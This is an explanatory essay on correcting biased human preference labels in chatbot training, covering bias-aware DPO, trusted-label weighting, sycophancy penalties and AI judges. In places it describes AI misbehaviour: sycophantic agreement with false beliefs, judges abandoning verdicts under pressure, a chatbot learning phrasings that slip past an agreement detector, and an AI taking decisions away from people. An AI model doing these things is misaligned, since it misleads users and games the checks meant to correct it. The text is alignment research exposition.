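A developer who knows which rater gave each label can also learn how much the raters' biases differ, though not how large each bias is. Suppose one rater's choices favour comforting answers by 0.8 on the log-odds scale, and another's favour them by 0.2 on the same pairs. Both raters compared the same answers, so the difference of 0.6 must come from the raters. But the biases are 0.8 and 0.2 if comforting answers deserve no advantage, and 0.3 and −0.3 if they deserve an advantage of 0.5.

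Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that, in general, labels determine each rater's bias relative to the others if the raters' assignments overlap enough, but never the bias they all share. For example, comparing raters could reveal that those who had spent weeks on distressing material lean towards validating answers, but not if every rater had done so.

Ferrara and colleagues modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer names a feature in advance, such as length, and the training estimates how much raters favour it for its own sake. To test this, they added signatures to AI answers and simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured names associated with women and with Black Americans. The starting model used each kind of name about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised the favoured names to between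 96% and 99%, while the corrected version kept them between 49% and 61%.

A signature has nothing to do with the quality of an answer, so the corrected chatbot's target behavior was easy to specify. By default, the method keeps a feature about as common as it was in the starting model. Applied to comfort, this default would treat the raters' entire shared preference for comforting answers as bias. A developer can choose a different target but can't use the labels to justify it, and Ferrara and colleagues call the choice a normative decision.

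The method was also tested on 227 real raters, who favoured longer answers. It removed about half of the length that ordinary DPO had added. Longer answers are sometimes better, so it is unclear whether half was the right amount. The method also corrects only for features the developer thinks to name.

### Adding a few trusted labels

Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased could determine the shared level. For chest pain, the raters might be doctors who have the user's full history. The developer then has to decide how much to rely on these few expensive labels relative to the many cheap ones it doesn't trust.

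Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out the best mixture. Earlier methods insisted on removing all the bias, which meant that chance error in the small trusted set limited their accuracy, however many cheap labels they added. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less chance error. If the cheap labels are almost unlimited and don't help predict individual trusted ones, the trusted labels should get a share of the weight equal to

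$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the bias of the cheap labels, $n$ is the number of trusted labels and $S$ is the variance of a single trusted label. The cheap labels get the rest.

Suppose users' labels overstate the preference for comfort by 20 percentage points, and doctors, who are about evenly split, label 400 pairs. The doctors' labels should then get over 98% of the weight. If users' labels are only three points off, the doctors' labels should get 59%, which leaves 1.2 points of the distortion in place. If doctors labeled only 100 pairs, 2.2 points would remain. This weighting gives the most accurate estimate of the percentage on average, but training can enlarge the remaining distortion. If the unbiased preference is an even split, a shift of 1.2 points still produces a chatbot that comforts people 62% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$.

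The developer also has to estimate $B$ from the same small set. With 400 doctors' labels, the typical chance error is 2.5 points, so a three-point bias would be hard to distinguish from chance. Frankel and colleagues adjust the mixture automatically during training, which worked better than earlier methods in their experiments. They designed their method for a few human labels and many AI-generated ones, and treated the human labels as the truth. If frightened people had supplied the human labels, the method would have pulled the AI labels towards the distortion.

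Absolute judgements are another kind of outside measurement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with reward models that estimate both how good an answer is and how much its value varies. Comparisons alone can't separate the two, but it becomes possible with labels that record whether each answer meets two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". A frightened user may also be too quick to call a comforting answer excellent, so correcting a shared bias requires labels from someone else.

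### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Horter and colleagues have a language model judge how trustworthy each label is, so that doubtful ones count for less. The method has four steps:

1. The judge looks at the prompt, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula turns $D$ into a reliability for that label: $\beta = 1/(1+e^{-k(\theta-D)})$. Here $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls.
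3. The reward model trains on the labels, using each label's own $\beta$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The chatbot trains against that reward model.

With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a label with a 20% chance of being biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

This method can reverse a majority, which a single fixed $\beta$ can never do, because its $\beta$ depends on which answer the person chose. When two answers have equal scores, each label pushes the scores apart in proportion to its $\beta$. Suppose 60 people choose the comforting answer and 40 choose the blunt one, and the judge gives each comforting label a $\beta$ of 0.05 and each blunt label 0.95. The total push is 3 for the comforting answer and 38 for the blunt one, so the blunt answer ends up with the higher score. With this 60–40 split, that happens whenever the $\beta$ for a comforting label is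 less than two-thirds of the $\beta$ for a blunt one.

Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to trigger known biases. They reduced each case to a sound answer and a biased one, and generated labels in which the biased answer won one, three or five times as often as the sound one. Before any training, the chatbot chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

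| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers, fixed $\beta$ | Sound answers, adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

This is a large improvement, and training this way did not significantly lower scores on a separate test of truthfulness. But the improvement depended on how often the judge identified the bias. With three biased labels for each sound one, results improved by over 80 percentage points for each of the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time.

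For each kind of bias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed the scores if they did. Those examples are a small trusted set, so the method still needs outside information.

The biases in these tests were also visible in the text. Someone who keeps funding a failing project because they have already spent so much on it is making a recognisable mistake. But someone who prefers the comforting answer about chest pain may be afraid, or may have had a normal heart scan last month and not mentioned it, and the judge would read the same words in both cases.

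### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues leave the labels and the reward model as they are and subtract a penalty during the chatbot's training. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

$$r(x,y) - c\,A(x,y), \qquad c = \max\!\left(0,\ \lambda \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is the factor by which ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement. The penalty multiplies that factor by $e^{-c/\lambda}$, and the formula gives the $c$ that brings it down to 1. If training would already make agreement less common, $c$ is zero.

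If the chatbot has only one answer of each kind and the agreeing one scores 0.12 points higher, then $c$ is 0.12, which removes that advantage. With many answers, $c$ also depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, $c$ is about 0.4 at $\lambda = 2$ and zero at $\lambda = 0.5$, where ordinary training already makes agreement rarer.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while keeping the chatbot from agreeing with a false belief more often than the starting model did. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so the chatbot can still learn which of those answers are clearer or kinder. The correction doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had. If that model agreed 40% of the time, the corrected chatbot still will wherever a penalty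 applies.

Working out a separate $c$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady, but the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they did not test their own version.

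The main difficulty is detecting agreement reliably. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from mild endorsement. A chatbot trained against a flawed detector may learn phrasings that the detector misses. It might replace "you're right, it's a strained muscle" with "that would make a lot of sense", which reassures the user just as much.

The penalty also requires the developer to know that the belief is false, which is easy with trivia questions but harder with chest pain. A user who blames a strained muscle may be right, and a penalty for agreeing would teach the chatbot to contradict people who have judged their own symptoms correctly.

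### Replacing people with AI judges

Frankel and colleagues point out that AI judges have biases of their own, often favouring long or sycophantic answers. A developer might still use one to relabel everything, because it has no heart condition or job to worry about. But if one judge labels every pair, its errors all come from the same source, so extra labels don't cancel them.

Wu tested how firmly AI judges hold to their choices. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their decisions. In one condition, the next message calmly thanked the model for choosing the answer it had rejected. In another, the message named the model's choice correctly but explicitly pressured the model to abandon it.

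Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account of their choice 1.5% of the time or less, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Under social pressure, the thirteen models with usable results gave way far more often, at a median rate of 91.4%. Many models that had firmly corrected a calmly stated mistake about their choice abandoned that same choice when someone pressured them.

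The models' resistance to the false account also depended partly on having their own earlier explanation available. When Wu first had them give a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false account, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models also accepted it more often when their original preference within a pair had been weak. A small distortion in human labels also does the most damage on these close pairs.

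The 91.4% doesn't measure how often AI labels are wrong. A judge that labels training data normally gives its verdict once, and nobody argues with it afterwards. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. The result matters more if the pressure is inside the conversation the judge is reading. A user who writes "I'm sure it's just a muscle, please don't scare me" is putting pressure on the chatbot, and might sway the judge too. Wu did not test this, but a developer easily could, by adding such sentences to some prompts and counting how many verdicts change.

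### Who may overrule a preference

All these corrections let somebody decide that people didn't mean what they chose. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They answer that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people reason badly, and they argue that a chatbot shouldn't pass those errors on to its users.

Their answer assumes that a true preference lies beneath the biased one. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always so, since some labels reflect a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on context, and some none at all. If a label reflects no preference, correcting it supplies one. Overruling people can also reduce their control over decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how an AI system that maximises its estimate of what an irrational person wants can do better by that measure if it takes decisions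 away from that person.

Whether a correction is legitimate depends on why the developer asked people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a rater can have. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under "evidence", they help establish something independent of the developer, which may be a fact or what a community thinks. Under "authority", they settle a question because they represent the public, much as a legislature does. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. For the chest-pain answers, that might look like this:

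| Question for raters | Role | When the developer may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Does pain on the stairs call for a doctor? | Evidence about a fact | When there is better evidence, or good reason to think fear distorted the answers |
| Would most people find the blunt answer cruel? | Evidence about people's views | When the raters don't resemble the people in question |
| Should the chatbot sound formal or chatty? | Extension | Whenever the developer disagrees |
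| Should it press a warning on people who have asked not to hear one? | Authority | Not merely because the developer dislikes the result |

Methods for removing bias fit the first row best, where a rater can be mistaken, and the last row worst, where a rater's preference can be a considered choice. For example, someone at risk of Huntington's disease may have thought hard about whether to learn their odds and decided against it. An AI judge that marked their preference for a gentler answer as motivated reasoning would overrule that decision. A developer could still reject votes on such a question if the raters had been misinformed or pressured, but the objection would be to how the votes were collected.

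Coyne also warns against "misattribution," in which a developer claims to defer to raters while keeping control of the outcome. A company would be guilty of this if it discounted most of the labels favoring comforting answers and then announced that people prefer its blunt new model. It could avoid the charge by publishing which labels it discounted and why.

Correcting a rating does not overrule the person who gave it. A frightened user has every right to ignore a warning and stay at home, and correcting their thumbs up doesn't change that. But once the rating enters the training data, it also affects what the chatbot tells other people with chest pain, and the user has no special authority over that.
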